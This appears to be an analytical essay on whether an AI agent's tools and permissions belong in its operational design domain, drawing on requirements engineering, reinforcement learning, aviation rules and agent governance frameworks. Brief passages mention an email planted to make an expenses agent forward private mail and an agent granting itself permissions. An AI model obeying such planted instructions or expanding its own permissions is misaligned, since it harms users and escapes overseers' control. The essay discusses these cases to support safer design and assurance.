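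The machine can only lock and unlock the barrier. It can't make anyone insert a coin, and it receives no signal when a visitor has gone in. Controlling the lock is enough to fulfil the customer's wish only because of the indicative facts, since a visitor who can't push can't enter. If the lock wears out, people will get in free even though the software is working as designed. An engineer who had recorded the lock's strength as something the software achieves might never think to inspect the lock.

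*The meaning of requirements* (Jackson, 1997) expresses this as E, S ⊢ R, meaning that the environment facts E and the machine's specified behaviour S together entail the requirement R. Asking which environments make the entailment true for a fixed S and R has the same form as D(c), with "the risk is at most r" as the requirement. This parallel is an inference, and it is imperfect because Jackson's formula is about logical proof and D(c) is about degrees of risk. But both separate facts about the world from choices about the system and concern whether the two together are good enough.

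An optative statement is not necessarily a configuration setting. "Entries should never exceed payments" expresses a wish about the zoo, not a setting of the computer. Zave emphasises this in her own summary of the work, saying that for requirements the environment is "the only thing". A tool or permission is more like the cable between the computer and the lock, because it determines which events in the world the machine can cause.

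van Lamsweerde, in *From Worlds to Machines*, makes a related point about an automatic handbrake. The driver might release it with a button or a spoken command, or the controller might infer that she wants to start. Each option gives the controller a different set of events in common with the world around it. An email tool gives an agent such events too, which may be why people are tempted to list it as part of the environment. But the designers choose the connection, and they don't choose what arrives through it.

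### Contracts between a component and its surroundings

Carmakers have to fit together brakes, sensors and software from different suppliers, and assume-guarantee contracts are a formal way to specify each part. A contract is a pair (A, G), where A is the set of assumptions about the component's environment and G is the set of guarantees about the component. In *The Algebra of Contracts* (Incer Romeo, 2022), a component implements the contract if it meets G in every environment that satisfies A. Contracts separate assumptions from guarantees because no component can meet its guarantees unconditionally.

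*Contracts for System Design* (Benveniste, Caillaud and colleagues, 2018) defines a contract more abstractly, as a set of correct implementations and a set of legal environments. Benveniste and colleagues argue that writing contracts makes hidden assumptions explicit and assigns responsibility for each one. They also say that suppliers' parts often have to be redesigned because nobody had fully described the conditions of use, such as interference from other parts that share the same resources.

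A contract might require the car to stop before any standing obstacle if the road is dry and the view is clear for 91 metres. The car with the 100 km/h cap implements this contract. Changing 91 to 36 makes the contract more demanding, because the car must then meet the same requirement in more environments. Only the car with the 60 km/h cap implements the second contract. In Incer Romeo's terms, the second contract refines the first, which means that any car that implements the second also implements the first. The slower car could therefore replace the faster one wherever stopping is all that matters. If the guarantee G also included arrival by noon, the slower car might not be an acceptable substitute.

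The speed cap doesn't fit naturally in A. If it were there, the carmaker would be promising that the car will stop if something keeps it below 60 km/h, and somebody else would have to limit the speed. The cap fits better as a property of the implementation or as a promise in G. The same reasoning applies to an agent's permissions when one company builds and configures the agent. It works less well for a company that only supplies the model, because that company can't set its customers' permissions and has to assume something about them.

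Contracts give less guidance on what should happen outside the domain. If the assumption A is false, the contract requires nothing of the component. Formally, a contract that guarantees G is equivalent to one that guarantees "G, or else A is false", so a car whose contract assumes there is no thick fog can crash in thick fog without breaking it. Vehicle standards also require a fallback after a domain exit, and an agent's contract would need a separate clause to require one.

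### Three practical tests

These ideas suggest three questions about any line in an agent's ODD. Does the fact hold when the agent is absent? Who can change it? Does the agent or its deployer enforce it, or can they only observe it? These questions are inferred from work on cars, lifts and turnstiles, and each gives a wrong answer in some cases.

The absence test comes almost directly from Zave and Jackson. The University of Waterloo's *Terminology*, a course page based on their 1997 paper, says that an indicative statement describes the environment "as it would be without or in spite of the machine". The expense system's nightly cap on hotel bills passes the test because it would exist even if the company had never bought an agent. The agent's permission to use the email tool fails, since there would be no such permission without the agent.

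A planted message that tells an agent to forward emails is an awkward case. Nobody would write one if agents did not read email, but it is plainly part of what the agent has to face. Jackson deals with a similar difficulty. New systems change their surroundings, for example by altering traffic patterns or people's habits, and the facts that matter are those that hold once the system is in operation. For an agent, it is therefore better to imagine removing only this agent and its settings for an afternoon than to imagine a world without agents. The malicious message would still be in the inbox, but the agent's permissions would be gone.

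Asking who can change a fact is also a good first test. The carmaker can change the speed cap but not the rain. Jackson and Zave hold that control over an event is never shared. If the machine and the environment can both start the same kind of event, Jackson and Zave divide it into two kinds. By that rule, an email that an employee sends from a shared account and one that the agent sends from it would be different kinds of event. The rule is looser for states, which either side can sometimes change.

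Knowing who can change a fact may not show whether it describes the environment or the system's configuration. A UN regulation sets the 130 km/h limit on ALKS cars, so no manufacturer can raise it, yet it is still a limit on the car. The same administrator may also control both the agent's permissions and the company's expense system. It helps to ask what the administrator would have to alter. Raising the hotel cap affects every employee who files a claim by hand, whereas withdrawing the email tool affects only the agent.

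A car enforces its own speed cap but can only detect rain. Van Lamsweerde observes that developers can negotiate or weaken a statement about what should happen, but not one about how the world is. He also identifies two kinds of statement that are harder to classify. An expectation, such as "The driver shall press the acceleration pedal" if she wants to start, is a rule for people that the machine cannot enforce. A domain hypothesis, such as the claim that nobody uses a handbrake below –50°, describes the world but could turn out to be false.

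One such line for the expenses agent is "only employees will send requests". If the agent checks a login before it reads a request, the company enforces the line. If the company has only told its staff not to share the address, the same line is an expectation, and the agent may well hear from outsiders. Enforcing a condition doesn't change what it describes. Even with the login, this one describes the people who send requests, and they are no more part of the agent than visitors are part of the turnstile's computer when it locks them out.

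| Statement | True with the car or agent removed? | What would one alter to change it? | Enforced or observed? | Best classification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The road is wet | Yes | The road surface | Observed | Environment |
| The car never exceeds 60 km/h | No | The car | Enforced | Configuration |
| The agent may use the email tool | No | The agent's settings | Enforced | Configuration |
| The inbox holds a malicious message | Yes | The inbox | Observed, if the agent notices | Environment |
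| Hotel claims above the nightly cap fail | Yes | The expense system | Enforced, but by the expense system | Environment |
| Only employees send requests | Depends on what keeps others out | The login check or people's habits | Either | Unclear as written |

The one-afternoon version of the absence test is the most reliable of the three. The question about change is a useful check on it, as long as one asks what would have to be altered as well as who could alter it. Enforcement is the weakest test for classifying a line, as the hotel cap shows, but the most useful for deciding what to build. A company can verify an enforced setting before the agent starts work, but if it can only observe a condition, it has to keep watching for as long as the agent runs. When the tests disagree about a line, it is often because the line makes two claims. For example, "Only employees send requests" would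 be clearer as one line about the login check and another about who might try to get in.

The tests work only if one already knows what counts as the agent. Jackson treats "machine" and "environment" as relative terms. For the developers of an operating system's kernel, the environment includes the other programs running on the same computer. Similar cases arise with agents. If the expense system stores a list of what the agent's account may do, the list remains when the company removes the agent for an afternoon, even though it applies only to that agent.

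## Where does the agent end and its environment begin?

The answer depends on what counts as the agent. If the agent is only a language model, its tools and permissions are part of its environment, and an ODD may correctly list them beside receipt languages. If the agent is the model as a company has set it up, the tools and permissions are configuration. Reinforcement learning researchers usually draw the boundary close to the part that makes decisions, while some AI textbooks include much more in the agent. Anyone who calls the mixed list an error therefore has to justify their choice of boundary.

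### What the agent cannot change

Reinforcement learning studies systems that use numerical rewards to learn which actions to take. Sutton and Barto's standard textbook, *Reinforcement Learning* (2018), calls the learner and decision maker the agent and everything outside it the environment. At each step, the agent observes a state s, picks an action a from the set A(s) of actions available in that state, and receives a reward r and a new state s′. A function p(s′, r | s, a) gives the probability of each new state and reward, and completely describes how the environment behaves.

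In the chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, Sutton and Barto treat anything the agent cannot change arbitrarily as part of its environment. By this rule, a robot's motors, joints and sensors usually belong to its environment, as do a person's muscles and skeleton. Rewards are also outside the agent, even if a circuit inside the robot computes them, because they define the robot's task. The boundary marks the limit of the agent's absolute control, not of its knowledge. For example, someone may know exactly how a Rubik's cube works and still be unable to solve it.

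One example is a robot that collects empty drink cans in an office. The agent decides whether to search, wait or go back to recharge, and the only state is whether the battery is high or low. All the agent observes of its "environment" is therefore the charge level of the robot's own battery.

Applying the rule to the model inside the expenses agent puts permissions in the environment, though this is an inference from reinforcement learning. The model can propose sending an email, but it can't give itself permission to send one. If the company withdraws that permission, the problem changes but the model stays the same. A researcher could represent this by removing "send" from A(s), or by leaving it there and changing p so that every attempt returns an error message.

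The textbook section *Agents and Environments* draws a related distinction between a command and the action that results. An agent may issue a command to buy twelve rolls of paper at $2.10 and not get them, because the shop has run out or the price has changed. A model's command might also fail because the model lacks a permission.

Taken literally, the rule would put a deployed model's weights, the numbers fixed by training, outside the agent, because the model usually can't change them. No one writing an ODD would want to draw the boundary there. The rule suits a learner that adjusts its own behaviour, which is what Sutton and Barto had in mind.

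Sutton and Barto treat the boundary between agent and environment as a choice. They allow it to be in different places for different purposes, and one robot may contain several agents, each with its own boundary. In an exercise, they ask whether the boundary for a person driving a car should be at the pedals and steering wheel, the tyres, the muscles, or the choice of destination, and whether there is any fundamental reason to prefer one of these. In practice, they say, choosing the states, actions and rewards settles the boundary. Their rule therefore allows a permission to be treated as part of the environment but doesn't require it.

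### A taxi with a horn

Russell and Norvig's textbook chapter *Intelligent Agents* seems at first to give even more support to a mixed list. They advise designers to begin by specifying the "task environment", which includes the agent's sensors and its actuators, the parts through which it acts. Their description of an automated taxi looks like this, slightly shortened:

| Performance measure | Environment | Actuators | Sensors |
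|---|---|---|---|
| Safe, fast, legal and comfortable trips; profit | Roads, other traffic, pedestrians, customers | Steering, accelerator, brake, signal, horn, display | Cameras, sonar, speedometer, GPS and others |

So there is a respected precedent for listing a horn as part of an environment, at least in the wide sense of "task environment". In the column headed "Environment", the word has a narrower meaning. That column contains only things the taxi will meet, so the horn is not in it.

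The wide meaning makes sense for a programmer who has to write the taxi's software for a given set of cameras. Russell and Norvig call task environments the "problems" to which rational agents are the "solutions", and the programmer can reasonably treat the cameras as part of the problem. Later in the chapter they define an agent as its program plus its architecture, a computing device with sensors and actuators, which makes the cameras part of the agent. The two passages are compatible if one reads the first as a brief for the programmer and the second as a description of the finished taxi.

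Under this model, an agent's ODD would have one column for tools and permissions and another for target systems, counterparties and content sources. This supports keeping them in one document, but as separate lists. *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models* (2024) makes a similar division for agents built on language models. It distinguishes the external environment from an agent's "adaptive repertoire", the set of ways the agent can interact with that environment. The repertoire would include tools, although the paper acknowledges that it sometimes overlaps with the environment.

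### The same game with two boundaries

In *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary*, Jiang (2019) used a video game example to examine whether it matters where we draw the line between agent and environment. A program learns to play from the images on the screen, after software shrinks each one to a lower resolution. One can treat the shrinking as part of the environment, which then supplies small images, or as part of the agent, which then receives large ones.

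The choice of boundary affects the optimal value function, Q*, which gives the expected total reward from taking an action in a state and playing optimally from then on. Two different screens may look the same once shrunk, so moving the boundary changes what counts as a state, and Q* generally changes with it. But many learning algorithms behave the same wherever the boundary is drawn. For those algorithms, Jiang says, the boundary is "only a subjective choice" once the method of approximating Q* is fixed.

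The result can be odd. Suppose two situations, A and B, are equally likely, and the only available action earns a reward of 1 in A and 0 in B. A learner that can't tell them apart predicts a reward of 0.5 in both.

The learner earns 0.5 on average whether the blurring happens in the environment or in the agent, but the standard theory guarantees different amounts. If the blurring is in the environment, there is only one situation, with a random reward that averages 0.5. The prediction of 0.5 is exactly right, and the theory guarantees an average reward of 0.5. If the blurring is in the agent, the true values are 1 and 0, so the same prediction is wrong by 0.5 each time, a mean squared error of 0.25. The guarantee is then 0.5 − 2√0.25 = −0.5, which is useless because the reward can never be negative.

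This suggests separating an agent's performance from claims about that performance. Jiang points out that the expected return of a fixed policy, from its usual starting conditions, doesn't depend on the boundary, since anyone can estimate it by running the policy many times and averaging the returns. Similarly, moving the boundary doesn't change how often the expenses agent forwards private emails to a stranger. But the claim that the agent is safe throughout its domain may be true with one boundary and false with another.

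The mathematics doesn't determine which side is the agent. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (Abel, Bowling and colleagues, 2025) defines an agent as a function that turns a history of actions and observations into probabilities for the next action. An environment turns such a history into probabilities for the next observation. Swapping the labels "action" and "observation" therefore turns every agent into an environment and vice versa. If the expenses agent exchanges emails with a hotel's booking agent, for example, either can be treated as the agent and the other as its environment.

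This symmetry supports the objection less than it seems to, because it holds once somebody has chosen an interface between the two sides but doesn't determine where that interface should go. The company still knows which of the two agents it is responsible for.

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue more broadly, in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, that nearly every agent has many plausible boundaries. They cite the physicist Niels Bohr's example of a stick, which may or may not count as part of the person wielding it, depending on the activity. The same is perhaps true of an agent's email tool. Their argument is philosophical, without a formal proof, and they leave open which principles for choosing a boundary are defensible.

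### Aviation's two domains

EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, has had to make this choice for systems that contain a machine-learning part. Its concept paper on machine-learning applications defines two domains, one inside the other. The operational domain (OD) is for the whole AI-based system, and the operational design domain (ODD) is for what EASA calls the "AI/ML constituent", the part that contains the trained model.

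EASA's terms are easy to confuse with those in the vehicle standards. EASA's OD, unlike ISO's, is specific to a particular system, so a carmaker would call it an ODD. Werner, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation*, warn that EASA and the automotive industry use the term ODD for different concepts.

The constituent's ODD is more detailed than the system's OD because engineers use the ODD to choose training data. The ODD may also need different kinds of attributes. Werner and colleagues extend ISO's three classes of attribute with a group for parameters that other components of the same system introduce. They also add a column for the sensor that supplies each kind of data.

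Suppose an aircraft's position sensor has some error. The sensor is part of the aircraft, so the error is internal to the whole system. The neural network that receives the readings has to work despite an error it cannot control, so for the network the error is an external condition, much like bad weather. Engineers can therefore record the same attribute as internal to the system and external to the constituent without contradiction. EASA requires them to trace the parameters of the constituent's ODD to those of the system's OD "when applicable", and a parameter that arises inside the system may have no counterpart in the OD.

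The outer domain in the aviation scheme, however, also includes attributes of the system itself. Werner and colleagues base the scheme's taxonomy on ISO 34503 and, like ISO, place these attributes among the dynamic elements. The scheme has an extra level, but this doesn't settle the dispute over the subject vehicle.

EASA uses a more useful order of work, in which applicants first determine what the system is, using the definition in their own field, and only then define its OD. For equipment on aircraft, EASA cites a definition of a system as a combination of related items that perform a function. For air traffic management, EU law defines a "functional system" that includes procedures and people as well as equipment. An air traffic controller may therefore be part of the system, whereas the definition that would cover a cockpit instrument mentions only "items".

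EASA's concept paper is guidance for a limited class of systems, which excludes reinforcement learning and models that keep learning in service. Extending it to language-model agents is an inference. EASA has since moved towards formal rules. It opened a consultation on detailed specifications for trustworthy AI on 10 November 2025, according to the Czech Civil Aviation Authority's *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025). Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* reports that the operational domain is one of the proposal's main topics.

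### Three boundaries for the expenses agent

The expenses agent has at least three plausible boundaries. The narrowest contains only the model. The next contains the configured agent, which is the model with its harness, instructions, tools and permissions. The widest contains the organisation that deploys it, including the employees who approve payments and the expense system they use.

EU law on air traffic management and ordinary AI terminology both provide precedents for the organisational boundary. According to Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents' *Agents Situated in Environments*, an agent can be an advice-giving computer coupled with a human who supplies its perceptions and carries out the task. An expenses agent that needs a manager's approval for every payment is similar.

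The table assumes that the company runs both the model and the expense system itself.

| Fact | Model alone | Configured agent | Deploying organisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model has certain weights | Inside | Inside | Inside |
| The agent may use the email tool | Outside | Inside | Inside |
| The expense system rejects hotel claims above the nightly cap | Outside | Outside | Inside |
| A stranger sends a malicious email | Outside | Outside | Outside |

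The permission is an environment attribute if the agent is the model alone, and a configuration setting if the agent is the configured system. It is also a setting for the organisation, which can change it at any time. If D(c) is the set of environments that a configuration c can handle, drawing the agent's boundary around the model moves the permission out of c and into the environment.

The objection is right about permissions, but some classifications are the same under all three boundaries in the table. Each boundary encloses the one before it, so choosing a wider one can only add items to the agent. The stranger's email is outside all three and the weights are inside all three, so only the items in between depend on which boundary is chosen.

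That order no longer holds if the company rents its model. The supplier may update the weights without asking, so a careful company might treat the model as part of its environment, like the electricity supply.

Different boundaries suit different parties. A model supplier doesn't know which permissions its customers will grant, so its ODD might include "the model has no permission to send email without approval" as an assumed condition. The company that sets those permissions would find it more useful to define the domain as what lies outside the configured agent. An insurer that covers the company's losses may care mainly about the organisation, because a careless manager can cause losses as large as the agent can.

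Choosing the configured agent also determines how to classify an expense system's list of what the agent's account may do. The list is part of the configuration if the company sets it for this agent and includes it in what it tests, even though the list is stored on the expense system's computers. Similarly, a robot's rewards may be outside the agent even though a circuit in the robot's body computes them.

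### Keeping the line in one place

A defender of the category-error charge can reply that whatever is being assured fixes the boundary between agent and environment, and that the error is to move the boundary partway through the analysis. Speed also depends on a frame of reference. A passenger sitting on a train is at rest relative to her seat and moving at 200 km/h relative to the track. This does not make speed arbitrary, but a calculation has to use the same frame throughout.

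Suppose the company tests its expenses agent while the agent is allowed to read email but not send it, and a year later somebody turns on sending. The company needs new tests whether it draws the boundary around the model or around the configured agent. In the first case, the model's environment has changed, and the old tests don't cover the new one. In the second, the company now has a different agent and has to work out its domain again.

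The company can avoid the tests only by switching boundaries. It might argue that permissions belong to the environment, so the agent has not changed, and then that the inbox and the expense system have not changed, so the agent is still within its domain. The first claim relies on the model's boundary and the second on the configured agent's. Each claim is reasonable on its own, but the conclusion is wrong under either boundary.

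Jiang found a comparable problem in machines that learn by imitation. A game-playing program may plan its moves by copying the computer's entire memory, including the generator of the game's random events, so it can effectively predict what will happen next. A second program may then try to learn from those moves, but its boundary with the game is different because it has access only to the screen. Jiang proves that in an extreme case such demonstrations can be completely useless to the learner.

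The reply therefore succeeds, but it leaves a weaker charge. Listing permissions may be exactly right in an ODD for a model alone. It becomes a mistake when the ODD is supposed to describe the domain of the configured agent, because the permissions are then already part of the agent. This mistake is closer to drawing the agent's boundary inconsistently than to a category error.

"Whatever is being assured" also leaves room for abuse, because somebody has to decide what that is. A supplier who assures only the model can blame every bad outcome on the customer's choice of tools, while the customer can blame the model. Jiang's two guarantees for the same behaviour, 0.5 and −0.5, show how much may depend on where the boundary is drawn, even when moving it changes nothing in practice. One safeguard is to test the whole arrangement as well as its parts, since the rate of actual failures doesn't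 depend on the boundary. Another is to follow EASA and give each level its own domain, then trace the attributes between levels, so that a supplier's assumption about permissions becomes a setting the customer has to check.

Neither safeguard is enough if the agent can change its own permissions. By Sutton and Barto's rule, a permission that the model can grant itself at will is no longer part of its environment, so the boundary between agent and environment moves while the agent is working. The company then has to either prevent the agent from changing its permissions or decide in advance which ones it may add and test it with all of them.

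## How do published frameworks for AI agents treat tools and permissions?

Most published frameworks for AI agents treat tools and permissions as limits on the agent and describe its environment under a separate heading. Listing the tools an agent is authorized to use describes the agent, so a framework misplaces tools only if it presents them as part of the operating domain. Of five frameworks published between 2023 and 2026, only one lists the system's own software in an operational design domain (ODD), and it leaves out the agent's permissions. A more common problem is a single entry, such as "access to external systems", that covers both a setting of the agent and a fact about its environment.

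### What each framework is for

Two of the five use the term ODD. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) proposed writing ODDs for AI systems in general, including models such as GPT-3 that have no set purpose. Trail of Bits, a security company, first published the paper, and a new version appeared in June 2026. Khlaaf objected that auditors tested the general properties of these models without asking where people would use them, and that nobody could assess the risks of so many possible uses. Aviation regulators, by contrast, certify a particular aircraft design against particular requirements rather than trying to approve a "generic" vehicle. Khlaaf's ODD is meant to limit the circumstances a risk assessment has to cover.

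Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, use an ODD to bound the states of the world in which an agent may act. In their proposed architecture, an agent's plan has to pass three layers of checks. The first compares the plan with the user's intentions and the organisation's policies, the second examines the current state of the world, and the third monitors the action while it happens. Each layer has an assume-guarantee contract that holds with some probability. This is a position paper, so it sketches the architecture rather than presenting a working system.

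The other three are guidance for organisations. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), is about limiting risk, partly by restricting what an agent can reach. Its latest version, 1.5, dates from May 2026 and was updated in June. More changes may follow, since a minister told Singapore's parliament in October that the government was reviewing its frameworks for increasingly autonomous agents, according to CNA's *Singapore government running trials to understand how to implement AI agents responsibly* (2026).

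The World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2025) classifies agents so that they can be compared before evaluation and risk assessment, but the classification sets no limits. The report's 2026 sequel, which has the same title, introduces the Agent Capability and Authorization Profile (ACAP), a record of what an organisation has authorised one agent to do in one workflow. Using the same agent in another workflow requires another ACAP.

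The table sorts the dimensions of all five frameworks into three columns, taking the configured agent as the boundary. None of the frameworks uses these columns, so the sorting is inferred from how they describe each dimension. "Configuration" here covers anything about the agent itself, including results of its settings, such as how predictable it is.

| Framework | Environment | Configuration | Mixed |
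|---|---|---|---|
| Khlaaf | Application or domain; protected characteristics | None | Users and agents; vector; assets |
| Bensalem and colleagues | Physical and social dimensions of the ODD | Autonomy level; permitted actions and tools; how far the agent may go between checkpoints (all outside the ODD) | Perceptual, contextual and governance dimensions of the ODD |
| IMDA, risk factors | Domain and use case; task complexity | Scope of actions; autonomy; whether an outside party supplies the agent; system complexity | Access to sensitive data; access to external systems; reversibility of actions |
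| World Economic Forum, 2025 classification | Use case; environment | Function; role; predictability; autonomy; authority | None |
| World Economic Forum, 2026 ACAP | None | Identity and scope; authority and consequential events; controls and enforcement | Operating context |

The ACAP has three more sections, for evaluation evidence, monitoring and sign-offs. These record what people have found out and approved, so they don't belong in any of the columns.

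### Source code in an ODD

Khlaaf takes the term from American work on automated driving. The paper's own driving example uses only road type and weather, but its taxonomy has five categories that cover much more. Two are mostly about the world. "Application/Domain" covers fields such as health, law and finance, and "protected characteristics" covers facts about people, such as age, disability and language. "Users/Agents" includes end users and the people whose data the system holds, as well as the workers who label its training data and the various roles of a "human in the loop". "Vector" is the route by which a hazard or attack arises, which can be input data, the model's architecture, parameters or source code, or APIs (the interfaces through which programs call one another), among others. "Assets" ranges from money and staff to "tooling" and the components of the AI system.

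It is hard to see how source code could be an operating condition. A developer can exclude hospitals from a system's ODD, and a hospital can check whether it is excluded, but a system can't leave its source code the way a car leaves a dry road. Although a particular version of the code could be a condition, installing a different version changes the system rather than its surroundings.

The entry makes more sense in the table where Khlaaf applies the taxonomy, which has a row for each hazard and a column for each ODD category. In one row, a calculation in a self-driving car's planning software produces a value that isn't a number. The value spreads to the speed limit, and the car accelerates out of control. The assessor writes "Automotive & Transportation" under application and "Source Code" under vector. "Source Code" is the location of the fault, which is useful to know, but it isn't a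 condition that the makers designed the car for.

Another row concerns a skin cancer classifier whose training data doesn't properly represent some groups of patients. It is more likely to miss a cancer in a patient who isn't white. The assessor enters health as the application, training data as the vector and race as the protected characteristic. The hazard depends on both kinds of fact. The patient's skin tone, a fact about the world, would be harmless with a better classifier, and the gap in the training data would matter much less in a clinic that never saw patients from those groups. In the notation used earlier, these patients are outside D(c), and retraining the classifier might bring them in.

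Khlaaf intends assessors to go through every category and subcategory and consider the hazards that arise from their combinations. Each row then keeps together the facts that jointly cause a hazard, which a flat list of conditions can't do.

The taxonomy therefore serves two purposes that require different contents. A checklist for finding hazards has to include the inside of the system, because many faults are there, but an operating envelope for a finished system should leave it out. Khlaaf uses "ODD" for both. Khlaaf also defines safety as protecting the environment from the system and security as protecting the system from its environment. To apply that distinction, an assessor has to decide where the system ends and its environment begins, and the ODD categories offer little help with this.

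Khlaaf's framework is a poor precedent for an ODD that lists an agent's permissions, although it is the most open of the five to the criticism that it puts facts about a system in its domain. The taxonomy includes "tooling" because an organisation needs to protect it from tampering or loss, and Khlaaf does not say there whether the AI system may use it. Khlaaf invites others to add categories, so a later writer could choose to add "permitted tools".

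### An ODD with the tools outside it

Bensalem and colleagues keep permitted tools out of the ODD altogether. They start with W, the set of all world states that the agent could reach during deployment. The ODD is a certified subset of W, with five dimensions:

- physical, such as geometry and obstacles
- perceptual, such as visibility and which sensors are available
- contextual, such as time of day, occupancy and access restrictions
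- governance, such as authorisation regimes and policy zones
- social, such as restricted roles and privacy constraints

The first three dimensions come from existing ODD practice. Bensalem and colleagues added the last two because language-model agents work inside institutions. They call several of the dimensions "configurations", meaning arrangements of the world, such as the layout of a building, rather than settings of the agent.

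The autonomy envelope, which is separate from the operational design domain (ODD), specifies which tools an agent may use. It is written E(ŵ) = (L, Π, H), where ŵ is the system's estimate of the current state of the world, L is the level of autonomy, Π is the set of permitted actions and tools, and H is how far the agent may proceed before a checkpoint. If the ODD allows the agent to act at all, the envelope determines how freely it may do so.

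Their example is a care robot. A caregiver asks it to visit Rooms 12, 15 and 18 before three o'clock, check on the residents, bring water if they need it and not disturb anyone during rest periods. A clinical procedure is under way in Room 15, so the operational layer blocks that visit. The corridor to Room 12 is badly lit, but it remains within the ODD as long as the robot stays below a certain speed, much as the car can drive in thicker fog with a lower speed cap. The speed limit depends on the corridor's lighting but is not itself a feature of the corridor.

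The envelope reverses the direction of D(c), since it starts with the environment and gives the settings the agent should have. If a layer can adjust the settings as conditions change, then the natural ODD is the set of states that at least one available configuration can handle:

W_ODD = {w : risk(c, w) ≤ r for at least one available c}

Bensalem and colleagues do not give this formula, but it is an inference that fits their example. The set includes the dark corridor, which a slow robot can handle, but not Room 15, because no setting of the robot would make a visit acceptable during the procedure. A system that can adjust its settings has a larger domain than one with fixed settings. For instance, an expenses agent might lose its permission to send email whenever a filter detects a suspicious message in the inbox, but continue reading receipts. Its tools would change several times a week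 without the agent leaving its domain.

The framework separates the layers by when the necessary information becomes available, not by category. A system can compare a plan with a policy before it has observed anything, but it can't tell whether a corridor is dark until it has sensor data. This is close to the earlier question of whether a company enforces a condition or can only observe it. The same subject can therefore come up in both layers. For example, the first layer rejects a plan to enter a room during rest hours, although "time of day" is also a dimension of the ODD in the second.

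The separation between environment and agent isn't complete. The perceptual dimension includes both visibility, which is a property of the corridor, and sensor availability, which is a property of the robot. The governance dimension could likewise contain a rule that nobody may enter Room 15 during a procedure, which would exist without the robot, or a rule that this particular robot may not enter, which is one of the robot's permissions. Even W depends slightly on the agent, because a new tool may let the agent reach states it couldn't reach before.

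Keeping tools out of the ODD lets Bensalem and colleagues distinguish two kinds of drift in a deployment. In environmental drift, conditions move away from those of the certified ODD. In generative drift, the language model starts producing previously unseen kinds of plans, though conditions may be unchanged. If the ODD included facts about the agent's own behaviour, both could count as leaving the domain, and an operator would need to investigate which had happened.

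### Authority as a separate heading

The World Economic Forum's 2025 classification makes the clearest division between an agent and its context. Five of its seven dimensions are "agent characteristics" (function, role, predictability, autonomy and authority), and the other two, use case and environment, are "operational context". Authority covers permissions to use tools, interact with databases and execute transactions, and ranges from read-only access to full administrative control.

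In an accompanying article, the World Economic Forum (2025) describes autonomy and authority as design choices, not inherent properties of a system. A robot vacuum cleaner has low authority because it can only sense, move and clean, and it works in a fairly simple environment. A personal assistant may act across several platforms and see sensitive data, so it needs much more scrutiny. Giving the vacuum cleaner the ability to unlock the front door would increase its authority without changing its environment.

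Some details of the classification don't fit its structure neatly. One mark of a simple environment is a "finite set of states or actions". The actions available depend on the agent's tools, so a new tool could make an environment less simple even if nothing outside the agent had changed. The example of an operational context, a fraud detection agent at an online bank, includes the agent's access to transaction data, which is authority under the classification's own definitions.

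IMDA borrows the distinction between authority and autonomy but prefers the term "action-space" to "authority". An agent's action-space is what it can do, which depends on its tools and its permissions on those tools. Its autonomy depends mainly on its instructions and on how closely people are involved. IMDA also counts access controls and human approvals, along with the model, among the usual components of an agent, so withdrawing a permission changes the agent rather than its surroundings.

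IMDA similarly recommends limiting an agent's access to tools and systems, its autonomy and its "area of impact". It prefers controls that make an action impossible over instructions that tell the model not to attempt it. For example, a company that doesn't want its coding agent to search the web should block the search tool rather than rely on an instruction in the prompt.

The World Economic Forum's ACAP also puts permissions under their own heading. Section C divides the agent's actions into permitted, conditional and prohibited, and assigns an approver to each action with serious consequences. Section B, on operating context, covers the workflow, users, systems, kinds of data, languages and jurisdictions. These sections follow the same division as in 2025, but the summary table at the back of the playbook includes "Systems and tools listed" among the criteria for completing Section B,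 which puts tools in the operating context.

This could be harmless. A company's email service exists whether or not an agent uses it, so Section B might record that the workflow involves the service while Section C records whether the agent may send messages through it. Or the writers may not have thought that tools and systems needed separate treatment. The same table requires a new authorisation when "scope/context/tool/authority" changes, but that phrase lists tools separately from both context and authority, so it doesn't show which reading is right. At worst, the ACAP puts a list of tools in the wrong section of an otherwise well-divided record. It calls that section a "context" and doesn't claim that it is the domain the agent was designed for.

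### Single entries that combine the two

IMDA's risk factors include "Agent's access to external systems" twice, once for the severity of possible harm and once for its likelihood. The severity entry covers what the agent can do to those systems, such as leaking data to them or overwhelming them with requests. The likelihood entry covers what those systems can do to the agent, and contrasts an internal knowledge base maintained by trusted staff with the open web, where the data is untrusted and may include malicious instructions.

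Both versions depend on a permission, since an agent with no access faces neither danger. But the second also depends on who maintains the system being accessed, which the agent's permissions don't record. For example, two agents may have identical read access, one to a knowledge base that only employees can edit and the other to a forum where anyone can post. IMDA's illustration makes this difference clear, but a company that copied only the factor's name into a yes-or-no form would lose it.

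Reversibility is another mixed factor, because whether an agent can undo an action depends partly on its tools and partly on the world. Even if the agent's settings are the same, a meeting is easy to reschedule but an email to a customer is hard to take back, and a change may have created a contract in the meantime.

Both guides cover sandboxes, isolated spaces where software can run without affecting other systems, but they classify them differently. The World Economic Forum treats confining an agent to a sandbox as a way to constrain its context, while IMDA treats access to "sandboxes only" as the narrowest setting of an agent's action-space. Each classification describes part of the arrangement, because a sandbox both restricts the agent and contains the files and programs it encounters.

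Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) deliberately combine the kind of environment an agent acts in and its power to affect that environment into one property, efficacy. They present efficacy as a property of agents, not a list of operating conditions, so combining the two isn't a category error. Efficacy is a reasonable measure for a regulator who wants to know how much effect an agent could have. But an efficacy rating would be awkward as an entry in an ODD, since it could rise either because the agent had a new permission or because someone had moved it to a different setting.

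### The case for approving everything together

The best argument for a single list is that whoever approves a deployment has to know about both the agent and its environment, because risk depends on the two together. A manager who saw only the permissions, or only the context, couldn't estimate the risk she was approving. The World Economic Forum points out that the same underlying agent can present very different risks depending on whether it can send messages outside the company, change records, export data or make payments. The playbook also treats a change of workflow as a reason for a new authorisation.

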